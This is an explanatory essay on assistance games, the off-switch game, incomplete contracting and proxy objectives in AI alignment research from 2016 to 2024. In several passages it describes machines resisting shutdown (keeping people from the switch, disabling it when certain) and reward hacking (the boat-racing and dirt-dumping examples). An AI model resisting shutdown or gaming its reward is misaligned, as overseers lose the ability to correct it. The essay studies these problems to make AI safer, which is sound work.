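# How the originators of assistance games answered critics of preference-based AI alignment, 2019 to 2024

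## Assistance games and what they assumed about preferences, 2016 to 2018

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. The two players, a human and a machine, both receive the score given by the human's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour and here represents what the person wants. Only the human knows the function at first, so the machine has to learn about it from what the human does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They called it by the paper's title, or CIRL for short, and it later became known as an assistance game.

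Russell built an approach to AI safety on the model and presented it to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), whose first principle is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. Critics objected to this reliance on preferences. They pointed out that people change their minds, act against their own wishes and disagree with one another, and some doubted that machines should serve preferences at all. Between 2019 and 2024 Russell and his colleagues conceded some of these points and resisted others. Their starting point was the first papers, in which they had made strong assumptions about preferences and, in several places, acknowledged doing so.

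### The wrong objective, pursued well

The work challenged the common practice in AI of having the designer give the machine its objective. Russell had followed this practice himself in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he co-wrote that is one of the most widely used introductions to the subject. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he says that the designer supplies the objective in the first three editions, while the fourth treats it as a latent variable, a quantity that the machine cannot see and has to estimate.

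People leave things out when they give a system an objective. In a 2014 text reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell explains that if a system optimises a function of many variables, and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from the textbook in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

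The owner also can't count on the off switch. A machine that is off achieves nothing, or, in Russell's slogan, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A capable machine with a fixed objective therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces the remedy to 2014, when Russell, on sabbatical in Paris, decided that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. He then had to ask how a machine would know what that was. His answer drew on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique he had developed in 1998, in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain their actions. Back at Berkeley, he worked on a cooperative version with Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, and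 faculty members Abbeel and Dragan.

In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley under Russell's lead, with Abbeel and Dragan among its investigators. Most of its funding came from a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, recorded on Open Philanthropy's page *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). The page lists human inconsistency and "tradeoffs among humans and long-term stability of values" among the topics the centre might study. Much of what critics later raised was therefore already a possible research topic, at least in name, in the year of the first paper on assistance games.

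### The game, formally

Plain IRL would not do, for two reasons. A robot that watches its owner every morning and adopts the owner's reward function ends up seeking coffee for itself, which helps nobody. IRL also supposes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were there. Someone who hopes for help will slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into a single game, with these parts:

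- S, a set of world states.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters θ, together with the reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The form of R is common knowledge, and θ fills in what this particular human cares about.
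- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a draw from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step, both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it as the human acts. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

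Adding up rewards step by step is already a claim about what people are like. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same period, traces it to an assumption of "stationary preferences", under which the worth of any history is a sum of immediate rewards. His example strains it a little: smelling a rose is worth something, but not a hundred times in a row. (One can repair this by writing the count of previous sniffs into the state, at the price of a larger state.)

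Uncertainty about θ matters only because the robot can learn more about it. A robot that could never learn more about its reward could replace its distribution over rewards with the average reward and maximise that without changing its behaviour. In the game, the human's actions carry information about θ, so this substitution no longer works, and the robot can do better by waiting, watching or asking.

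The game is easier to analyze because θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't. The paper's first theorem reduces the two-player game to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, and a corollary shows that the robot needs to remember nothing about the past beyond its current belief about θ. However, the reduction treats the human and robot as if someone had programmed both to follow an agreed plan, which the paper describes as "clearly infeasible in reality".

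Solving the reduced problem was also slow, because a planner must consider every rule by which the human might turn a value of θ into an action, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of values. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the example of a kitchen where the human wants a sandwich or a soup, and each player can add one of three ingredients, or nothing, at every step. With ten possible recipes instead of two, the planner would have to consider over four million combinations of robot move and human rule per step. Their method cuts this to four, the number of moves available to the robot. The human knows everything the robot knows and also knows θ, so the planner can compute her best reply directly and ignore the other rules.

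Even so, the games stayed small for years. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work used around ten reward parameters or fewer, and uses about 10^400 for a building task. The definition of an assistance game has hardly changed. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the human observes θ and both players know the prior, as in the original definition.

### Paperclips and staples

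The 2016 paper has an example small enough to work by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human moves first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then moves once, and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. With p paperclips and q staples the reward is

θp + (1 − θ)q.

Let θ be 0.49. A paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot starts with a uniform prior, under which every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

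Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot does best by acting as if θ equalled the average of its belief. If it expects people to act as though alone, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below one half. The average of the values from 0 to 0.5 is 0.25, so it values a staple at 0.75 and 90 staples at 67.5, compared with 50 for a mixed batch. It therefore makes 90 staples, which are really worth 45.90 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have put θ at one half and made 50 of each, worth 50.

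| Human makes | Worth at once | Robot replies with | Worth of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.10 on the robot's. Her literal demonstration is worse than none, because a robot with only the uniform prior would have made 50 of each.

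Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice is worth 51 in total, so she should mix when θ is at least 41/92 and, by symmetry, no more than 51/92. This range is roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a person acting alone would mix only at exactly 0.5. The robot's replies stay the same when it expects this wider range, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues checked the effect in a larger setting, where a simulated robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a grid were valuable. A program also played the human. Over 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen to inform the robot did better on every measure than demonstrations that simply headed for the best spot. In a follow-up, they varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The results were best at an intermediate setting, because a robot that expects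 random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection cannot tell many of the possible reward functions apart.

To infer θ from seeing a person make a staple, the robot needs a theory of how her preferences lead to her choices, and this requirement is what matters for the later arguments about preferences. If she makes one of each, a robot that expects her to be teaching it will infer that she is nearly indifferent, while a robot that does not expect teaching will infer that she is exactly indifferent. A robot with a badly wrong theory would misread her however long it watched.

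### The off switch

The approach became well known through a result about a much shorter game. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the robot a proposed action worth U to the human. The robot has only a belief about U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the human, who either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

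Suppose the human is rational in the plain sense that she lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Write E for the average over the robot's belief. The three options are worth

- act at once: E[U]
- switch itself off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averages preserve this, so

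E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's choice might then prevent a mistake. This is an instance of a theorem familiar to economists, that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the human's decision about whether to use the switch.

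In an example from Quanta Magazine, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room. It estimates that the room's value to its owner is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10. If all values in that range are equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner would like the room, and the average value in those cases is 30. Asking first is therefore worth 18, compared with 10 for booking straight away.

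This argument depends on the human's decision tracking U. If she pressed the switch at random, letting the action through with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth only that fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by taking the better of acting and switching itself off. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning striking the power supply, gives the robot no information about U. A fallible human falls between these two cases. Suppose the hotel guest gives the wrong answer a fixed share of the time. On the numbers above, the robot does better to book without asking once that share exceeds about 31 per cent.

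Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler kind of error in the off-switch paper, with mistakes concentrated where little is at stake. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting comes to

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty and a more responsive human both raise Δ. Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, the toddler is a poor judge, and nobody would want an off switch within the child's reach.

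A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to the human. It is indifferent if she is perfectly rational, and it does better to bypass her if she is not. The arrangement is therefore safe only while the robot is uncertain. Designers cannot simply increase the uncertainty, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot identify an action worth proposing. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges a gap in its model, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Given another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

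Others soon tested how much the result depended on the particular formulas. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) characterises the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds the original paper's bell curve and error formula typically unrealistic. The core result has held up. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider several kinds of limited rationality and again derive that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also extend the analysis to options that the human cannot compare, which a single number U cannot represent.

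### What the model took for granted

Critics later attacked five assumptions: that the person has one fixed θ, that she knows it, that her behaviour shows it, that nothing the robot does can alter it, and that she is the only person in the game.

Two of these assumptions are built into how the games define the reward parameters, θ. The 2016 definition describes them as "static", and Malik and colleagues write this into their equations as a factor that equals one if θ is the same at the next time step and zero otherwise. Both players can change the world state, but neither can change θ. The game therefore cannot represent a person who acquires or loses a taste for opera, or a robot that gives her the taste. It follows directly from the definition that a machine in an assistance game cannot gain by changing what people want, since none of its actions can do so.

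The claim that the human knows θ is weaker than it sounds. In the off-switch paper, she only needs to act on her utility function. She cannot write it down, which is the whole reason the robot is uncertain about it. In his January 2017 slides, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell put quotation marks around "knows" and added that she usually acts according to θ. In the formal game, however, she sees θ before her first move and has nothing left to learn about it. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell limits this assumption to "the basic version" and points to a 2019 extension for people who don't know their own preferences.

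Perfect rationality was the first assumption to be dropped. "The Off-Switch Game" calls it a strong assumption and abandons it halfway through, and Malik and colleagues assume only that the human's choices depend, in a way the planner knows, on how valuable each action is to her. This allows for a great deal of error, but every error is still a departure from a true θ behind the behaviour, and the planner has to know the pattern of departures in advance. The model does not fit someone who has no settled view and makes one up when asked. In an essay for Edge written before the first CIRL paper, Russell had already described real people as "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed".

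The early assistance games include only one human, H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest in passing that H could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, but this gives humanity a single utility function and so hides all disagreement among people. The first CIRL paper mentions groups with competing objectives as an interesting extension but does not develop the idea.

These assumptions were deliberate. The January 2017 slides describe the plan as proving that people are better off with the robot, and then moving "the theoretical framework gradually towards reality". Russell called the assumptions behind such proofs "reasonable (if not strictly true)", and his later slides, from 2018 or after, list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the traits of realistic humans. It was unclear whether every assumption could be relaxed gradually. The model could accommodate human error, because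 a clumsy person still has a θ against which to measure how well the robot served her. A θ that changes, perhaps because of the robot, is harder to accommodate. Both the paperclip totals and the off-switch inequality measure benefit by θ, so if θ at the end differs from θ at the start, there are two standards for "better off" and the model gives no way to choose between them.

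## Incomplete contracts and social norms, an alternative from inside the project, 2018 to 2022

Assistance games exist because nobody can write down θ. In April 2018, the year before *Human Compatible* came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 CIRL paper, took up the same problem with Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California who also belonged to CHAI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared a reward function to a contract with gaps in it, and drew on what lawyers and economists had learned about such contracts over several decades.

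### Why contracts have gaps

Economists start from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent (the person doing the work) receives for every action in every possible state of the world. It would align her interests perfectly with those of the principal, the person she works for. In practice, almost nobody can write one. Even a simple agreement such as "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

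Some gaps in contracts exist because people cannot foresee everything, or because planning and drafting a term for an unlikely case is not worth the effort. Parties leave out other terms because they would be too expensive to enforce or would depend on facts that a court cannot check. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then, or because they prefer to let a judge decide. Someone who notices a gap may also keep quiet because mentioning it would reveal private information.

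Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for nearly every reason that contracts are incomplete. Designers overlook side effects, stop engineering at some point, and plan to revise the reward later. They also want some things that no known technique can teach a machine, much as parties to a contract want some things that a court cannot verify. Only the strategic reasons carry over badly, because a designer does not bargain with the machine over its reward. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as contract theorists look for the best incomplete contract.

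An employee has interests of her own, while a machine in principle has only the goal its designer gave it. The 2018 paper replies that a trained machine acts on the reward as stated. Wherever that reward departs from what the designer meant, machine and designer are at odds, much as employer and employee can be.

Some results from economics then apply directly. If an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only one, strong incentives on that task draw effort away from the others. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. For a self-driving car, it may be better to limit the reward for speed so that it doesn't outweigh a weaker and less reliable reward for letting other drivers in.

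Another standard remedy is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of her choices. For a machine, this would mean giving it the true human utility function. An assistance game is meant to do something similar by having the machine infer that function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a photo-tagging system is also rewarded for the social network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and lack of bad publicity. Google's tagging software had labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. But these measures are also proxies, and a company's revenue leaves out much of what people value.

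### The boxes and the vase

The paper's main argument comes from law and uses a case that Dario Amodei and colleagues posed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase of water stands in its path.

The paper's comparison can be written as a formula, though the paper gives none. If a delivered box is worth B, the time lost by walking around the vase reduces that value by d. The reward function does not mention vases, so going straight through is worth B and going around is worth B − d, and the robot knocks the vase over however small d is.

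A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with nothing in the contract about vases, walks around the vase. Breaking it would bring her a penalty, s, which could be a deduction from her pay, a lost job, a bad reputation, or embarrassment. Going straight is worth B − s to her, so she takes the detour whenever s is greater than d.

Lawyers would call s an implied term. Courts read such terms into agreements, and many more come from custom, without any court being involved. Both sides rely on them. The employer does not have to list every fragile object in advance, and the worker knows that her employer cannot hold her to something unreasonable, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out.

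A designer could add vases to the reward function, but s, which measures how much a broken vase matters, depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that a hospital's trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase and s is close to zero. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, s is large again. A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings would get the first case wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

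Like the worker, a machine would therefore have to predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrongful, including actions that no explicit rule covers, and count that predicted judgment as a penalty. Fines and dismissal are hard to transfer to a robot, so the penalty would have to be part of its design. The model for this is human guilt and shame, which people can feel before anyone punishes them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research in which very young children protest when someone breaks an arbitrary rule of a game they have only just learned. They offer no algorithm for either ability and no experiment, so the proposal remained a research agenda.

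### Rules without a direct benefit

A machine that learns norms by watching people will encounter many that seem pointless. Later in 2018, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield asked in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* why groups have such norms. They call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it does not, as with many dress codes. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it intensely.

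Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine; they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A machine trained by inverse reinforcement learning to pick out the steps that make an arrow work might well drop the rest. It would then be breaking the same rules as one man in the group who makes his arrows 2.3 metres long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the village.

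Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an explanation based on information. In a group without police, a rule holds only if bystanders are willing to punish violations, and a member deciding whether to stay needs to know how many bystanders are willing. She learns a little about this from every interaction governed by a rule. Silly rules add more of these interactions, with little at stake.

In the model, each interaction involves two randomly chosen members, a victim and a bystander, and a third party who decides whether to break a rule. A share q of the members always punish when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small amount c in each interaction to signal that they are punishers, and the third party obeys only if the bystander is one. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the third party obeys and loses 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2q − 1.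 Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members know all the rules but not q, which they estimate from what they see. They can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so, ignoring c, they should stay if q is above one half.

Silly interactions come on top of the important ones. If they make up a share d of the total, there are 1/(1 − d) interactions for each important one, or ten when d is 0.9. To keep the value of future important interactions the same, the model replaces the discount factor γ with

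γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

When signalling is free, more silly rules are always better for the members. In the proof, a newcomer watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. As d approaches 1, this number grows without limit, but the expected number of important interactions among them, √(1 − d), shrinks to zero, so she learns q very accurately before she has risked anything. With d at 0.9999, she sees 100 interactions, and the expected number of important ones is 0.01.

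With a positive cost, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to use simulations. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members and tracked how many members stayed. In the first scenario, q was 0.6 and members were already confident of this, as though they had seen 30 punishers and 20 others. Silly rules only did harm here. At a cost of 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed, as the arithmetic would suggest. With d at 0.9, a punisher loses 0.02 ten times for each important interaction, a total of 0.2, which equals the interaction's average value to the victim.

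The second scenario kept q at 0.6 but made the members unsure of it. With cheap signalling, about 75 per cent of the groups with d at 0.9 survived 250 time steps, averaging 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules, if they survived, lost most of their members before they settled. In the third scenario q had actually fallen to 0.4, so members would do better to leave. Groups with many silly rules broke up within a few time steps, while the others took much longer. The paper counts this in favour of silly rules, because members found out sooner that the group was no longer worth belonging to.

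No machine learns a norm in these simulations, and the members know every rule from the outset, so the lessons for AI are inferences from the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that treats all rules alike will predict that speed limits vary as much from place to place as dress codes do. When it cannot comply with every rule, it will also cut back equally on rules that protect people and rules that do not. They leave open what would happen if many machines, such as self-driving cars, ignored the silly rules and so deprived people of information about one another.

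### Learning to punish

The 2018 model makes the simplification that punishing takes no skill. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) dropped it. Raphael Köster and several of the others were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Gillian Hadfield was again a co-author.

They trained populations of twelve agents, each with its own neural network, and put eight at a time into a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. The agents saw only coloured pixels and at first acted at random. Eating a berry earned 4 points. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point for each further berry. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

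The researchers compared three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, and an agent that hit a marked eater with the beam gained a net 15 points instead of losing 20. The third version kept this taboo and added an identical one on a harmless berry.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came long after they ate it. The taboo meant they were penalised sooner, and agents in both worlds with rules learned to stay away. They learned faster and more thoroughly where there was also a silly rule. Even a well-aimed punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, yet for a while the groups with the silly rule earned more overall. Across ten successive periods of training, the difference was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and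 remained so in the fourth and fifth after correction for multiple comparisons, but it had disappeared by the end.

Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. Agents use the same skill to chase and hit a violator whatever the rule, but they have to learn separately which berries to avoid. A second taboo gives them more violators to practise on early in training. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more at the start spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39, which is not statistically significant with 15 populations. The researchers also placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule were more inclined to punish the marked agent and less inclined to eat the poisonous berry.

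The two studies give different reasons why silly rules help. In the 2018 study, members could tell from the rules whether enforcement was working, while in the 2022 study agents learned from them how to enforce. The preprint of the second study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), reports that the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. Köster and colleagues acknowledge there that they supplied the norms and did not show how norms emerge. They also supplied the reward for punishing, so the agents upheld the taboos to earn points.

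The world in the study contains no human whose wishes a machine might serve, and DeepMind itself describes the study as a way of modelling human culture. Researchers have since used silly rules to test language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them, chosen because they are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model has to learn them from how a community behaves.

### What an incomplete objective costs

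Hadfield-Menell also pursued the other half of the 2018 argument, which concerned the gaps themselves. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the contracting paper for the link between contracts and rewards, and ask how much harm it does to leave something out of a reward.

In their model the world has L attributes that a person values, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. She gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then maximizes this proxy.

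Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of their scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer puts only revenue and quality into the proxy. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system keeps the two scores in each pair equal as it changes them.

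| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and quality were low and easy to improve. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising while the designer's outcome gets worse, and she ends up worse off than at the start.

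The main theorem gives the conditions under which this always happens. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the possible states of the world worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with those it includes eventually brings true utility down to any given u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If these sets are not all closed and bounded, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised without this result.

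Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute a little from there frees resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher on the proxy, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps improving the proxy must therefore also reach states worth less than u. Russell had warned in 2014 that optimisers push neglected variables to extremes, and the theorem shows when the damage has no limit. In the recommendation example the loss is small, because pushing diversity below zero would free no resources.

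Later results have both extended and qualified the worry. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy slightly rewards an intermediate step, and the best policy under that proxy stays at the step and never reaches the goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy, but adds that the proxy in its proof is not a natural choice and that the most natural proxies may turn out well.

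Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then look at two repairs. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Holding them constant is safe but may achieve little. In the first row of the table, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and quality cannot improve.

In the other repair, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and changes the proxy or switches the robot off. She should choose the attributes that currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, these are revenue and quality until all four scores reach 5, when she should stop. Combining the two repairs does better in general. She lets the robot trade the most and least rewarding attributes against each other, holds the rest fixed, and repeats. Starting from the first row, the robot would first bring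 revenue and diversity to 5 each, for a total of 18, and then do the same with quality and well-being, reaching the maximum of 20.

Correction works only under demanding conditions. The robot must not waste anything, so it may reduce diversity only to gain revenue or quality. Otherwise, the person's best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often she checks. It must not interfere with her corrections, a requirement that brings back the off-switch problem. She has to know at every step which attributes matter most to her.

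### Norms as target or as evidence

The theorem does not involve norms and measures every outcome by one person's fixed utility function, U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited rationality and groups of people to future work. They thank Russell and Dragan for advice, which suggests they were still working within the project.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further near the end of the contracting paper, where they call the learning of norms "a distinct research program" from the learning of preferences. A preference is one person's ranking of two options, while a norm is a pattern that arises among many people and, in their view, cannot be reduced to those people's preferences. They add that a person's preferences among socially sensitive actions may result from how she expects others to react. The worker with the boxes fits this description. A robot that watched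 her walk around the vase and inferred that she values vases would have misread her judgement about that particular room, and it would also take the detour when carrying trauma equipment.

But the same paper defines misalignment as a gap between the machine's reward and the true welfare of the people concerned, and it treats norms as costs added to a reward the designer has already chosen. "Legible Normativity" treats rules mostly as evidence a machine should use to work out what people value, although its Awá passage treats breaking them as an alignment failure in itself. In this work, norms fill in what the designer left unspecified. Proposals to replace preferences with agreement among people came later, and one of them, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), cites the contracting paper.

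There was good reason not to make norms the final standard. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* collects evidence that people often follow norms they do not endorse, or accept, without noticing, norms that do not suit their wants or needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to predict a community's reactions "whatever its content", and a machine that did only this would help to uphold those norms too. Criticising a norm requires some other measure, and the one these papers offer is benefit to individuals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count a rule as important only if obeying it directly makes someone else better off.

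## Preferences defined over whole future lives, 2019 onward

Judging a norm or a machine by how much it benefits individuals requires a definition of benefit. Russell holds that people benefit when they get more of what they prefer. *Human Compatible* (2019) defines a preference unusually broadly, as a ranking of whole future lives. Russell used this definition to answer several versions of the complaint that people have no settled preferences for a machine to satisfy.

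### Three principles and two films

The book offers three principles to people who design AI systems:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell means his three principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for a machine to obey, and he repeats them unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The second and third describe an assistance game in ordinary language. The first makes the machine entirely altruistic. The machine gives no weight to its own survival, although it may protect itself because its owner would rather not pay for repairs.

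Russell explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment. A person watches two films, each showing a life they might go on to lead, in so much detail that watching is a virtual experience of that life. Afterwards the person could say which life they prefer, or that they don't mind which. Russell thinks this is close to true of adults in general, whose preferences over future lives he calls "roughly consistent".

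The ranking covers anything a person might care about, however far in the future, including what happens to other people. It also covers how things come about. In an endnote, Russell considers someone who prefers a worse result without a machine's help to a better one with it. He says the machine should then leave her alone, unless perhaps it could help without her ever noticing, though she may have preferences about that too.

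People can have such preferences without acting rationally. Russell estimates that a lifetime involves about twenty trillion choices of how to move the body, and people cannot even find the right moves in chess. A chess player who blunders still prefers to win, and someone could likewise clearly prefer one of the two films without knowing how to bring about the life it shows.

### From films to lotteries

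A person choosing a career can't know which life will follow. Someone who takes a job in a library might end up running it, or might lose the job within a year. In another endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell therefore describes choosing a career as comparing two probability distributions over complete futures. Decision theorists call such a distribution a lottery, whether or not money is at stake. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) included lotteries in the definition of human objectives, which are "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". The essay leaves out the films but keeps the idea from the 2019 endnote.

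Lotteries matter because of a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from a few conditions, or axioms, on how a person ranks lotteries. A standard modern version has four:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
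- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as both gambles lead to the same thing otherwise.

Someone who meets all four conditions behaves as if she were maximising the average value of a utility function u, which gives each life a score. The scores come from her own answers. Give her best possible life a score of 1 and her worst a score of 0. For any other life x, ask her what chance of the best life, with the worst as the alternative, she would accept in exchange for x. If she is indifferent when the chance is p, then u(x) = p. Continuity ensures that such a p exists, and independence lets one swap each life in a lottery for the gamble she finds equally good. A lottery that gives her life x₁ with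 probability p₁, life x₂ with probability p₂ and so on then reduces to a single chance of the best life,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and she prefers the lottery for which this chance is highest.

Russell has asked his graduate students how likely a billion dollars would have to be before they gave up a guaranteed ten million for a chance at it. They said around 50 per cent. On a scale where getting no money scores 0 and getting a billion dollars scores 1, ten million dollars scores about 0.5, although it is only a hundredth of a billion.

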